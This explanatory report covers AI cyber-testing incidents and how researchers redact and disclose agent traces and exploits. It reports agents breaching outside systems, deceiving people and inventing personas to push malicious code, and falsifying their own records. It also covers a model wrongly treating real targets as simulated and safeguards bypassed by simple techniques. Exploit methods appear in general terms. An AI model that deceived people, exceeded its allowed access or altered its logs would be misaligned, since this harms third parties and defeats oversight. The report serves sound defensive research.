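Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received its decisive alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using them on this test. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

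OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and published the technical report on 26 August. The report describes the attack in detail but calls one affected company only "Organization 1". METR's investigators, two from its own staff and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, it limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, but readers can't check this without the transcripts.

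OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and shut down the research model. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test and reinforcement-learning run that uses tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The advice on 27 June might have been different under that rule.

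### AISI's test and a real software project

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. It was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents were supposed to find protected data inside a simulated network. AISI let them download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

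In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to other people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

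The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. A monitor designed to watch the agents during the test might have caught the activity days earlier, but AISI did not have one.

The prompt did not forbid the agents from deceiving people or misusing the internet. In some runs, it also contained a mistake that made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

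Later experiments also suggest that a model may ignore the difference between real and simulated people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning might accept the claim that the targets are simulated. In its summary of this work, AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

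AISI published its account and a technical report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI did not name the project or the developer who had warned its maintainer, but SC Media later named both. Leaving out the names offered limited protection because much of the episode had taken place in public on GitHub.

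AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs the tests, and was resuming most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests.

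### Anthropic's tests and three outside organisations

Anthropic's cases came from a mistake in a test's set-up. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the error to an environment provided by another company. The earliest incidents occurred in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name the victims and that the two it reached had not noticed anything.

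Researchers can catch a mistake like this by trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before a run starts. After the incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. It let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

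### Whether AI laws apply to a failed test

These incidents have also raised the question of whether AI laws apply when a test goes wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and other developers could argue that the Commission has no power over such tests, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That argument could cover OpenAI's research prototype, but it is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype.

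The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test counts as such testing once it reaches another company's servers. The companies running the test could reply that the phrase in the Act refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and that they never planned one. Even if they are right, Article 2 requires exempt research to obey other EU law, so national computer-crime laws would still apply.

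The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, has a similar gap. It cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the bill would make developers report serious events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI might not have to report a repeat of the incident if it happened during a test.

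### What a paper can claim

Researchers can say that "no third-party systems were involved" in an experiment only after they have looked for contact with outside systems. In mid-July, OpenAI could have made this claim about ExploitGym in good faith and been wrong. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because victims may not notice an intrusion or may not know whom to blame.

Network records need to come from a machine that the agent can't control, because the agent's trace is not sufficient evidence. METR found that agents had studied ways to alter their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The network records should also cover any shared service that the agent uses, since the service may have connections of its own.

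A paper that makes the claim should state:

- which outgoing connections the researchers recorded, and where in the network they recorded them;
- who or what reviewed the records, and whether this happened during the runs or afterwards;
- what would have stopped a run automatically;
- any contact with an outside system, and whether the researchers told its owner.

None of this requires them to publish the raw records, which might contain passwords or the addresses of victims.

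For the archive extractor, the researchers could report that the container had no network connection, that a separate firewall recorded all traffic from the host machine, and that they checked the record after every run and found no unexpected connections. A small team can do this easily. Without such a record, the team can describe the limits it set, but it can't say that the agent stayed within them.

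## Redacting traces and exploits

Network records can show which systems an agent connected to, but researchers need its trace to see how it found a flaw. Attackers want the trace for the same reason. Researchers can redact the most dangerous parts before publishing it, but this offers less protection than it used to. Rebuilding a missing step often took an expert days, while in 2026 a model that anyone can download did comparable work in hours.

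### What a trace contains

Suppose the archive extractor is a real product called BoxLift, and its maintainers don't yet know that the path check is missing. The name and the trace below are invented.

| Step | What the agent did | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the source code of BoxLift 2.3 | The target and its version |
| 2 | Noticed that the function `save_entry` joins a stored file name to the folder's path without checking where the result leads | The place and type of the flaw |
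| 3 | Built an archive, which BoxLift rejected because of a wrong checksum | A mistake to avoid |
| 4 | Built a second archive, whose file stayed in the permitted folder because BoxLift had shortened the name | A route that fails, and a hint about one that might work |
| 5 | Built a third archive, which put the marker file in the neighbouring folder | A working input |
| 6 | Wrote a note for later tasks: list every place where a program builds a path from outside data, and test each one with a marker | A method for attacking other programs |

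The tool outputs also contain material unrelated to the flaw. A folder path includes a researcher's name, and an error message includes the paid API key that the harness uses to call the language model.

The value of steps 3 and 4 is easy to overlook. The security blog msuiche describes five days of logs from an agent working on an exploit. It rates the list of ruled-out routes, "the part of exploit work nobody posts", above the agent's partial successes, because the agent recorded the experiment that ruled out each route. An attacker with such a list can skip the same dead ends. Scientists also need the list, because an agent that succeeds on its third attempt is different from one that succeeds on its three-hundredth.

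### Four reasons to redact

The most urgent reason to redact is an unpatched flaw. Until the maintainers fix BoxLift and users install the fix, anyone who has the product's name and the third archive can attack those users. Even a test that uses only old flaws can uncover new ones, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days during such a test.

The note in step 6 would help someone attack any program that unpacks files, even after BoxLift's flaw is fixed, and hiding BoxLift's name wouldn't change that. The researchers could protect BoxLift's users by removing the target and keeping the general method. If they want to avoid teaching the method, they could cut the reasoning and name a target that is already fixed.

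Traces can also contain secrets and personal data, such as passwords, keys and private messages. This is a particular risk when an agent contacts outsiders, as agents did in AISI's July test. Leaked names are harder to deal with than leaked keys, because researchers can't cancel them. Readers rarely need this material to check a result. If researchers replace each item with a consistent label, such as "KEY 1", readers can still see where the agent used the same key twice.

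The last reason to redact is to keep answers out of later tests. An agent with web access could find the third archive in a published trace, and a future model could learn it in training. This reason applies even to a planted defect that threatens nobody. One remedy is to keep some tasks private, as the CWE-bench team did.

Researchers should state the reason for each redaction, because the reason determines how long the material should stay hidden. They can restore a masked exploit after a fix ships, but benchmark answers have to stay hidden for as long as the benchmark is in use, and personal data should stay out permanently.

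### Five levels of redaction

Each level in this table removes more than the one above it.

| Level | What readers see of the BoxLift run | What they can still verify |
|---|---|---|
| No redaction | All six steps and all three archives | That the exploit works, by running it |
| 1. Mask payloads | All six steps, with labels in place of the archives | That the missing check exists in the source code, and how the agent found it |
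| 2. Rename symbols and targets | The same steps, with "Program A" and "function 1" in place of the names | The order of the steps, the number of attempts, and whether each conclusion follows from the output before it |
| 3. Summarise steps | "The agent read the code, suspected a path flaw, failed twice and then succeeded" | Whether the summary agrees with the reported number of attempts |
| 4. Publish outcomes only | "Success on the third attempt, after 14 minutes and $2 of model fees" | Whether the totals in the paper add up |
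| 5. Publish nothing | No record of the run | Nothing |

Masking payloads stops people who can run an exploit but not write one. It does little to stop a programmer, who could read step 2 and build a new archive in an afternoon. The researchers also have to find every copy of the payload, since the agent may have repeated it in its reasoning, a script and its final report.

Renaming the flawed product makes it harder to identify, but if the trace quotes even one unusual line of BoxLift's code, a source-code search engine may find the original. Error messages, file formats and menu names can also identify the product, so Yang and colleagues had to remove such clues as well as the product names from their disguised programs.

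At the third level, readers lose most of their ability to catch mistakes. Suppose the marker in the neighbouring folder was left over from an earlier run and the third archive did nothing. A careful reader of the full trace might notice that the marker was older than the archive. The summary would report a success because its writer believed there had been one. Readers also can't check a summary for cheating, such as a visit to the grader's folder. Anonymised tables of outcomes have the same weakness and leave out the agent's reasoning.

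Researchers can use different levels within one paper. If they planted the flaw in BoxLift themselves, they could publish steps 1 to 5 in full, apart from any answers they want to reuse, and summarise only step 6. For a zero-day found in the same series of tests, they could publish only the outcome until the maintainers fix the flaw.

### Masked names can leave a signal

Renaming is based on the assumption that a flaw is much harder to recognise without its original names. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence against this in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*. They were trying to protect software by adding decoys, which are pieces of code that look vulnerable but are safe.

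The researchers built each decoy from a real flaw in the public catalogue. They kept the point where outside data enters the program, the route it takes and the dangerous operation at the end. They removed the details of the original project, and a language model turned the rest into a template. They then rewrote the template with the names and data types of the program they wanted to protect. Finally, they placed a condition that no input can satisfy in front of the dangerous operation. The defender can use secret numbers to prove quickly that the condition is impossible, but an attacker who has only the code would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to prove it.

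The researchers tested the decoys, called RedHerring, in 33 open-source projects with five models. The agents used 30.6% to 51.5% of their output to check decoys, and they found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws with the same budget. Even when the researchers warned an agent about decoys, it found 37.2% fewer flaws than it did with the same warning and no decoys.

So the structure of a known flaw can attract an agent's attention even when none of the original names remain. Working out what a redacted trace hides is a slightly different task. Zhang and colleagues designed the decoys to be attractive and gave the agents complete, working code. They also didn't ask the agents to identify the product a flaw came from.

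Their measurements suggest that a renamed trace of a successful attack can also help an attacker by showing which suspicion was right, which saves the work of checking the others. In 300 runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as many resources as forming one. An average run produced 32 suspicions and began to check 24 of them, and the agents gave up on 63% of the checks they began.

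For example, suppose an attacker can form ten suspicions about BoxLift at one minute each and check them at 11.1 minutes each. Working through all ten takes

$$10 \times 1 + 10 \times 11.1 = 121 \text{ minutes}$$

If a redacted trace shows that the flaw is in the code that saves unpacked files, the attacker might need only the one check, which takes about 11 minutes. To prevent this, the researchers would have to hide the flaw's confirmed location as well as the names.

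### RedAct: rewriting and watermarking

*REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tests a more selective method. Its system, RedAct, was built for a commercial problem, not specifically for exploits. A company may want to publish its agents' traces so that customers can check the work, but the traces may reveal formulas and procedures that took experts years to develop.

Researchers assembled 75 long tasks in seven domains, including DNA analysis, code review and control-system calibration. The tasks came with 154 *skills*, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that help an agent do specialised work. An agent with the right skills performed each task and left a trace. Other agents then tried to learn from the trace without seeing the skill files.

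RedAct redacts a trace in two steps:

1. A language model reads the task and the skill files and lists what needs protection, such as a formula, a threshold, an unusual choice of tool or a way of checking the result. A person removes duplicates from the list.
2. A second language model rewrites the parts of the trace that contain anything on the list, replacing specifics with general descriptions. It keeps the final output, the evidence of which tools the agent used, and the order of the steps.

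In the BoxLift trace, the list might include the function in step 2 and the layout of the third archive. The rewritten step 5 might read "built an archive that tested the suspected weakness and found the marker outside the permitted folder". Readers could still see that the agent used a tool, got a result and drew a conclusion from it.

To measure how much skill leaked, Xu and colleagues gave agents partial credit for completed steps and compared three scores:

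$$\text{skill transfer} = \frac{S_{\text{trace}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{skill}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

$S_{\text{none}}$ is the score without help, $S_{\text{skill}}$ the score with the original skill files, and $S_{\text{trace}}$ the score with whatever the agents learned from the traces. Averaged over six models, the score was 68.0% without help and 76.5% with the skill files. When one agent wrote a new skill file from the unredacted traces, the score was 73.5%, so the transfer was 5.5 ÷ 8.5, or 64.7%.

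| How agents reused the traces | Transfer from raw traces | Transfer from redacted traces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent wrote a new skill file | 64.7% | −5.9% |
| Several agents wrote and refined one | 67.1% | −20.0% |
| Agents looked up similar traces as examples | 44.7% | Below zero |

A negative number means the agents did slightly worse with redacted traces than with no traces, perhaps because the vague descriptions distracted them. Xu and colleagues report that the rewriting preserved the evidence needed for an audit.

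The 17 hardest tasks were an exception to the averages. On these, the transfer to an agent that wrote its own skill file fell only from about 53% to about 39%. The leak didn't appear when several agents refined the file, and 17 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. But building an exploit is more like the hard tasks than the easy ones, so the result is a reason for caution.

Using RedAct on security tests would raise two further problems. Its first language model relies on the skill files to decide what to hide. In a hacking test, the agent often works out its method during the run, so no such file exists and the researchers themselves would have to list what to hide. The experiments also measured reuse only on the same tasks, so they can't show whether a redacted trace about BoxLift would help someone attack a different extractor, which is the main concern about reusable skill.

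RedAct's second component is a *watermark*, a harmless habit that the owner inserts into some of the traces. The habit is a fixed action at the start or end of a task, an unnecessary check of the computer's settings, a set phrase after an error, or a repeated check after a tool returns its result. The owner links the habit to an activation phrase. If someone trains a model on the traces, the owner can give that model the phrase and see whether it shows the habit.

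With the fixed actions and settings checks, the owner's test detected 93.6% to 100% of the models trained on watermarked traces and wrongly flagged models not trained on them at most 1.9% of the time. But the owner has to be able to query the suspect model, and a criminal is unlikely to allow that. A watermark also can't reveal that a person has used a trace if they only read it.

Watermarking also makes a trace partly false, because the watermark is an action that the agent never took. Researchers who publish traces as evidence should either leave watermarks out or say that they added them.

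### Whether capable models can fill in the gaps

Mozilla has long used a mild form of redaction for Firefox. It adds security fixes to the browser's public source code before releasing the new version to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, could work out the reason. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it could.

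For each version of Firefox, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked alone, choosing which flaws to use and how to combine them. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

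GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to the published fixes. According to KIberblick, it rediscovered this flaw in every attempt.

The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Similarly, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, which ran the tests, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

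Epoch's study is strong evidence that hiding only the explanation of a fix no longer works for Firefox. It is weaker evidence about deeper redaction, because the model had the complete source code before and after each change, and a summary of the BoxLift run would contain much less. The six successes are also not independent, since the versions came out within six weeks and some attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed, although Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded.

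Withholding source code doesn't stop the strongest models either. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, from which it built eight working exploits. It also gave the model 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Firefox and Windows differ too much for the two success rates to show how much the missing source code hindered the model.

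In November, Google discovered an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). The discovery shows that someone outside research laboratories wanted this capability, but not that the tool worked on real victims.

### How little information an agent may need

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, had a similar experience with much less information. In August, he and his colleagues shared a security patch for discussion. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), he says such a discussion normally takes a few days and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. This time, his website received probes for that kind of flaw within about ten minutes. He concluded that automated programs were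 watching public code.

He then tried it himself. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he says his own agents could find the exploit when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could therefore have used it well before the patch was public.

This is one maintainer's account, not a controlled experiment. A probe is only an attempt, and someone who has already seen a patch may give an agent better hints than a stranger could. Still, the account suggests that a rumour such as "a path flaw in BoxLift" might be enough for an agent with access to the source code. A table of outcomes that names the product and the type of flaw would reveal as much. For a live flaw, researchers therefore need to hide that combination at every level of redaction, even if they publish no code or steps. Calling the target "an archive extractor" may not be vague enough if only a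 few such programs are in common use.

### What Epoch published about its own attacks

Epoch had to decide what to publish about exploits that worked on Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. It reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch released its full report two days later, followed by a public summary.

The summary gives the model, budget, time limit, versions and the attack's general stages. It omits the exploit code and prompts, and it names the Firefox release that contains the fix without saying which flaw the model used. Readers learn how cheap the attacks were, but they can't reproduce one from the summary.

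Two days was a short wait, because some users would not yet have installed Firefox 159, and Epoch's results suggest that an attacker could have studied the new fix to find the flaw. But the fix was going to be public anyway, and the report gave Mozilla and its users a reason to move faster. Leaving out the code kept a ready-made attack from people who could not have built one, but it also made Epoch's claims somewhat harder to check.

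### The case for open traces

If capable models can rebuild what researchers remove, redaction may hurt honest readers more than attackers. Those readers could lose material like the traces that the security company Theori published in August 2025. These are some of the traces from the system of cooperating agents that Theori entered in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) guides readers through them.

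The traces show failures that a score would hide. In one run on FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, the main agent asked several helper agents questions, but some ran out of turns and returned no answer. The main agent rephrased its questions and produced a proof of vulnerability after 40 minutes and about $4.25 in model fees. Theori points out that an agent can succeed despite faults in its harness, so success alone is a poor sign that the system works properly.

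Other traces help people who want to build defensive tools. While working on the database program SQLite, the system wrote a patch before it had an input that triggered the flaw. Once it had that input, it found that the patch was incomplete and tried again. On the web server Nginx, an agent repeatedly failed to apply its patch because the same lines appeared in several places. It succeeded by splitting the change into four smaller patches.

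Theori also published every attempt to produce a proof of vulnerability from one test run on Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from files. The set includes false alarms, attempts at proofs that may have been impossible, and attempts the system stopped because a parallel agent had already succeeded. In one case, an agent tried to show that an archive could place a file outside its folder. It failed with one archive format and succeeded with another. Readers can see that the agent changed its approach after the failures and did not simply recall an answer. They can also see how much of the budget was spent on unsuccessful work.

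Even Theori withheld most of its material. Its logs came to more than 100 gigabytes, and some described flaws that vendors had not yet patched. It published only selected traces for most of the programs, so readers can't use them to estimate how often the agents failed. Two published traces of successful runs also lack the crash report, which was too long for the harness to pass to the agent.

Theori's article included a working input for a SQLite flaw only three days after the maintainers had fixed it. The input triggers the flaw but does not take control of a computer. Publishing it was a risk that would be harder to justify now, because more people than in 2025 have an agent that could try to turn such an input into an exploit that does take control.

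Several of Theori's most useful example traces involve flaws that the competition's organisers or the company itself had planted in private copies of software. Publishing those traces put no users at risk, though readers could still learn attack methods from them.

### What redaction still buys

The reply to the case for openness is that imperfect redaction can still help if it delays an attack until more people have the fix, or makes the attack too expensive for some criminals.

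Epoch's figures show that the delay can be small. With a published fix to study, GLM 5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours and about $1,000 to produce an exploit. A finished exploit would have cut both to almost nothing. An extra day or two matters much more for a browser that updates itself within days than for routers and some phones, whose owners may wait weeks or months for an update.

The $1,000 also understates what a newcomer would have to spend. Epoch's work on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. Someone who had Epoch's prompts, harness and full traces could probably avoid part of that expense, so withholding these materials can be worthwhile even when the exploit itself is cheap to rebuild.

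Mozilla still thinks withholding is worthwhile. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has gone back to keeping regression tests private until a fix ships. These tests check that an old bug has not returned, and they can show an attacker how to trigger it. Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the browser and another to escape from its sandbox. If Mozilla never has fixes for both kinds waiting to ship at the same time, the public code will reveal at most one of the two kinds at a time.

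Both measures have drawbacks. Outside developers have to wait for the tests, and Antipov notes that staggering will require Mozilla to coordinate several parts of its development process. Mozilla has not announced a start date. Epoch's results suggest that the plan could make attacks harder without stopping all of them, since GLM 5.3 found one of the flaws it needed without a published fix.

Withholding traces may delay attackers for longer when the traces reveal a reusable skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM 5.3 was about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If a closed model works out a new attack method and its developer withholds the traces, attackers who rely on open models may have to wait roughly that long for one that can work out the method alone. The wait could be shorter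 if a person discovers the method sooner or the next open model closes the gap. Six months is long enough for defenders to prepare if someone tells them about the method.

### Testing a redaction before publishing it

Researchers don't have to guess how much a redacted trace gives away. They can borrow the measure that Xu and colleagues used and give the trace to a capable agent on an isolated machine. Suppose the agent attacks BoxLift 20 times under each of three conditions. These results are invented:

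| Help given to the agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Redacted trace | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Full trace | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The share of the trace's help that survives redaction is

$$\frac{55 - 20}{90 - 20} = 50\%$$

Half of the advantage remains, so the researchers should remove more. They could start with the location of the flaw, since the work on decoys suggests that a confirmed location helps an attacker a lot. If they are worried that traces teach reusable skills, they should repeat the test on other extractors, because a trace that no longer helps against BoxLift might still contain a method that works on them.

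Researchers should also have someone outside the team look for ordinary errors in the redacted trace. This person could check whether the agent opened forbidden files, whether the number of attempts is right and whether the evidence supports the claimed success. A trace redacted so heavily that neither an attacking agent nor an honest reader can use it has no advantage over a short table of results.

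The attacking agent should use the strongest model the researchers can get, without its usual safeguards, and have the public information that a real attacker would have. Even then, a low score applies only to that model. Someone can save the trace today and give it to a better model next year, so the researchers need to leave a margin for future models, especially if the flaw is in equipment that people rarely update.

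## Delayed release, controlled access and dated commitments

An exploit becomes less dangerous as users install the fix, so researchers who redact it from a paper can publish it later. Until then, they can show it to selected people, or publish a cryptographic hash of it that will later prove they already had it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure gives a program's maintainers time to repair a flaw before attackers can read about it. For BoxLift, the invented archive extractor, it would go like this:

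1. The researchers reproduce the flaw on the latest version, and a person checks that it is real. Anthropic uses outside security firms for this step, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).
2. They look for a private way to reach the maintainers, such as a security email address. A public bug tracker would alert attackers too.
3. They send the affected version, the effect of the flaw, a proof of vulnerability and the date on which they intend to publish. A tested patch saves the maintainers work.
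4. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write a fix. If they need longer, they ask for it.
5. The maintainers release the new version with a public notice, usually including a CVE number.
6. The researchers publish the details, sometimes after a further wait while users update.

Step 3 sets a date because some maintainers would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years without telling their users. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the usual period. A strict deadline can also hurt users, since the details may come out before the fix. Google and Microsoft quarrelled over this in 2015, after Google disclosed a flaw under its 90-day rule.

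People who build benchmarks also need a process for reporting flaws, because agents that attack current software find new ones. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set rules for reporting flaws in other people's software because the company expected more capable AI to make such reporting necessary.

### A benchmark that uncovered 23 new flaws

*MobileCybench* tested agents on 13 open-source Android apps, with downloads ranging from 10,000 to more than 10 million. The researchers ran their own copy of each app and its server, using invented accounts and data.

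This team wrote 495 *probes*, small programs that each check one security rule after an exploit has run. For example, one of the apps, Home Assistant, controls devices in a house and can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. One probe therefore checks whether an exploit has changed the phone's recorded location. The probe works whatever method the attacker used, so it can detect flaws that nobody knew about when the researchers wrote it. Many other benchmarks can score an agent only on flaws the researchers already know, or on obvious failures such as crashes.

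Of the 495 probes, 414 check rules specific to one app and 81 check general rules, such as that the app must keep running. The general probes ran only in the tests with a malicious app, where they detected none of the 80 successful attacks. A benchmark that checked only for general failures would have given all 80 a score of zero.

Each agent built a malicious app for the victim's phone and also acted as a remote user with an ordinary account on the same server. It had two runs of two hours each per task, and the task counted as a success if either run triggered a probe. The first two results columns cover agents that had only a disguised copy of the compiled app. The last column also includes runs in which agents had the source code.

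| Agent | Malicious app (13 apps) | Remote attacker (12 apps) | Different flaws exploited, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 16.7% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 16.7% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 16.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 16.7% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.4% | 16.7% | 6 |

With so few apps, chance could explain most of the differences between agents. Access to source code raised the overall success rate only slightly, from 28.8% to 32.8%.

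A probe shows which rule an exploit broke but not which flaw it used. To identify the flaw, the researchers replayed the exploit on vulnerable and patched builds, as the CyberGym team did. The researchers had such builds for 24 known flaws, called *reference flaws*, and the agents exploited 19 of them.

Twenty-three of the 24 reference flaws were new. The team found them while building the benchmark and running the agents, and reported them all. Maintainers have patched seven and acknowledged another five, which leaves 11 without confirmation. Six have CVE numbers. The remaining flaw, in an old version of the file-sharing program ownCloud, had been public since 2023, and in four successful runs the agent looked up the official notice about it. Agents could look up the new flaws in the same way once their details are public.

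### What the team released

| Material | Status |
|---|---|
| Harness, 13 test environments, all 495 probes | Public |
| Reference flaws, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version | Five public; the others will follow as their fixes ship |
| Agents' exploits | Private, with no release date, apart from most of one exploit for a Home Assistant flaw that has a fix |
| Run logs | Private, with no release date |

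The team will release the reference flaws once they are fixed, not on a set date. This protects users, but the material could stay private permanently if a maintainer never responds.

The agents could not see the probes during the test, because an agent that knew the rules could have aimed at them directly. The probes are now public, so a later agent with web access could read them. That agent would still need a working exploit, since the probes inspect protected data that an attacker can't simply fake. But it would know where to look, so its score would not be comparable with those in the table. The team could have kept some probes private for later tests, as the CWE-bench team did with its tasks.

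Attackers can read the probes too. Only 34 of the 414 app-specific probes detected a successful attack. The team does not say which ones, but it does give the number for each app. In one app, five of the eight probes for the malicious-app role detected an attack, so a reader who guessed that all eight did would be right about most of them.

The names of the apps may reveal more than the probes do. Agents succeeded in 39 of 40 runs against one named app, using two flaws whose details the team withholds. Anyone with a similar agent and the public test environment could probably find both flaws in an afternoon. If the maintainers have not fixed the flaws, keeping the exploits private does little to protect the app's users.

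Still, public probes help defenders. Maintainers can run a reported exploit against them and see within minutes whether it breaks an important rule, which is useful when reports arrive faster than people can read them. Writing the probes took about 30 hours per app.

### Exploits that survive the official fix

A fix does not always make an exploit safe to publish, because the fix may be incomplete. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like BoxLift. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, added a check to stop hostile archives from writing files outside the chosen folder. The check blocked the reported attack, but it could treat certain neighbouring folders as the permitted one. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

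Their system, P2Patch, looks for such gaps by making two agents work against each other:

1. An exploiting agent reads a description of the flaw and builds a proof of vulnerability. The harness runs it to confirm that it works.
2. A patching agent changes the program until that input fails.
3. The exploiting agent attacks the patched program, looking for another way to trigger the same flaw.
4. If the harness confirms a new way in, called a *bypass*, the patching agent has to block that as well.
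5. The attack and repair repeat for up to four rounds, or until the exploiting agent fails to produce a working bypass. The final patch must block every input collected so far without breaking the program's normal behaviour.

The list of inputs to block therefore only grows. If $E_r$ is the list after round $r$ and $e_{r+1}$ is the next confirmed bypass, then

$$E_{r+1} = E_r \cup \{e_{r+1}\}$$

The harness, not the agents, classifies each attempt as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, so a patch that stops the program from building earns no credit. It also undoes any change that the exploiting agent makes to the program or the patching agent makes to the attacks.

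The researchers ran the system on 101 known flaws in Java and C/C++ programs. In 41 of the runs (41%), the exploiting agent found a bypass after the patch had blocked the original input. It found 68 bypasses in all, but some may be slight variations of the same attack because the harness rejected only exact repeats. With models from three other families, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

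To test the final patches, the researchers wrote 390 other inputs that the agents never saw. The official fixes block 324 of them but not the other 66. Compared with a single repair attempt by the same model, P2Patch raised the average share blocked from 78.1% to 84.7% among the 324 and from 42.1% to 62.5% among the 66. It cost $2.09 per flaw, up from $0.45 for the single attempt.

Those 66 inputs are the most dangerous part of the work, because people who installed the official fix believe they are safe. The researchers checked whether later versions had closed each gap and sorted the inputs accordingly:

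| Does the input work after the official fix? | Does it work on the current version? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | Publish, except for 16 inputs whose test code would also reveal a withheld attack |
| Yes | No, a later change closed the gap | Publish |
| Yes | Yes, or not confirmed | Withhold 30 inputs until a fix ships or the maintainers agree that release is safe |

They withheld 46 of the 390 inputs, about 12%, but published the scores for every flaw. They found nine gaps that are still open in current code and reported them to the eight projects concerned. An open gap is not always exploitable, since an attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code in a real product.

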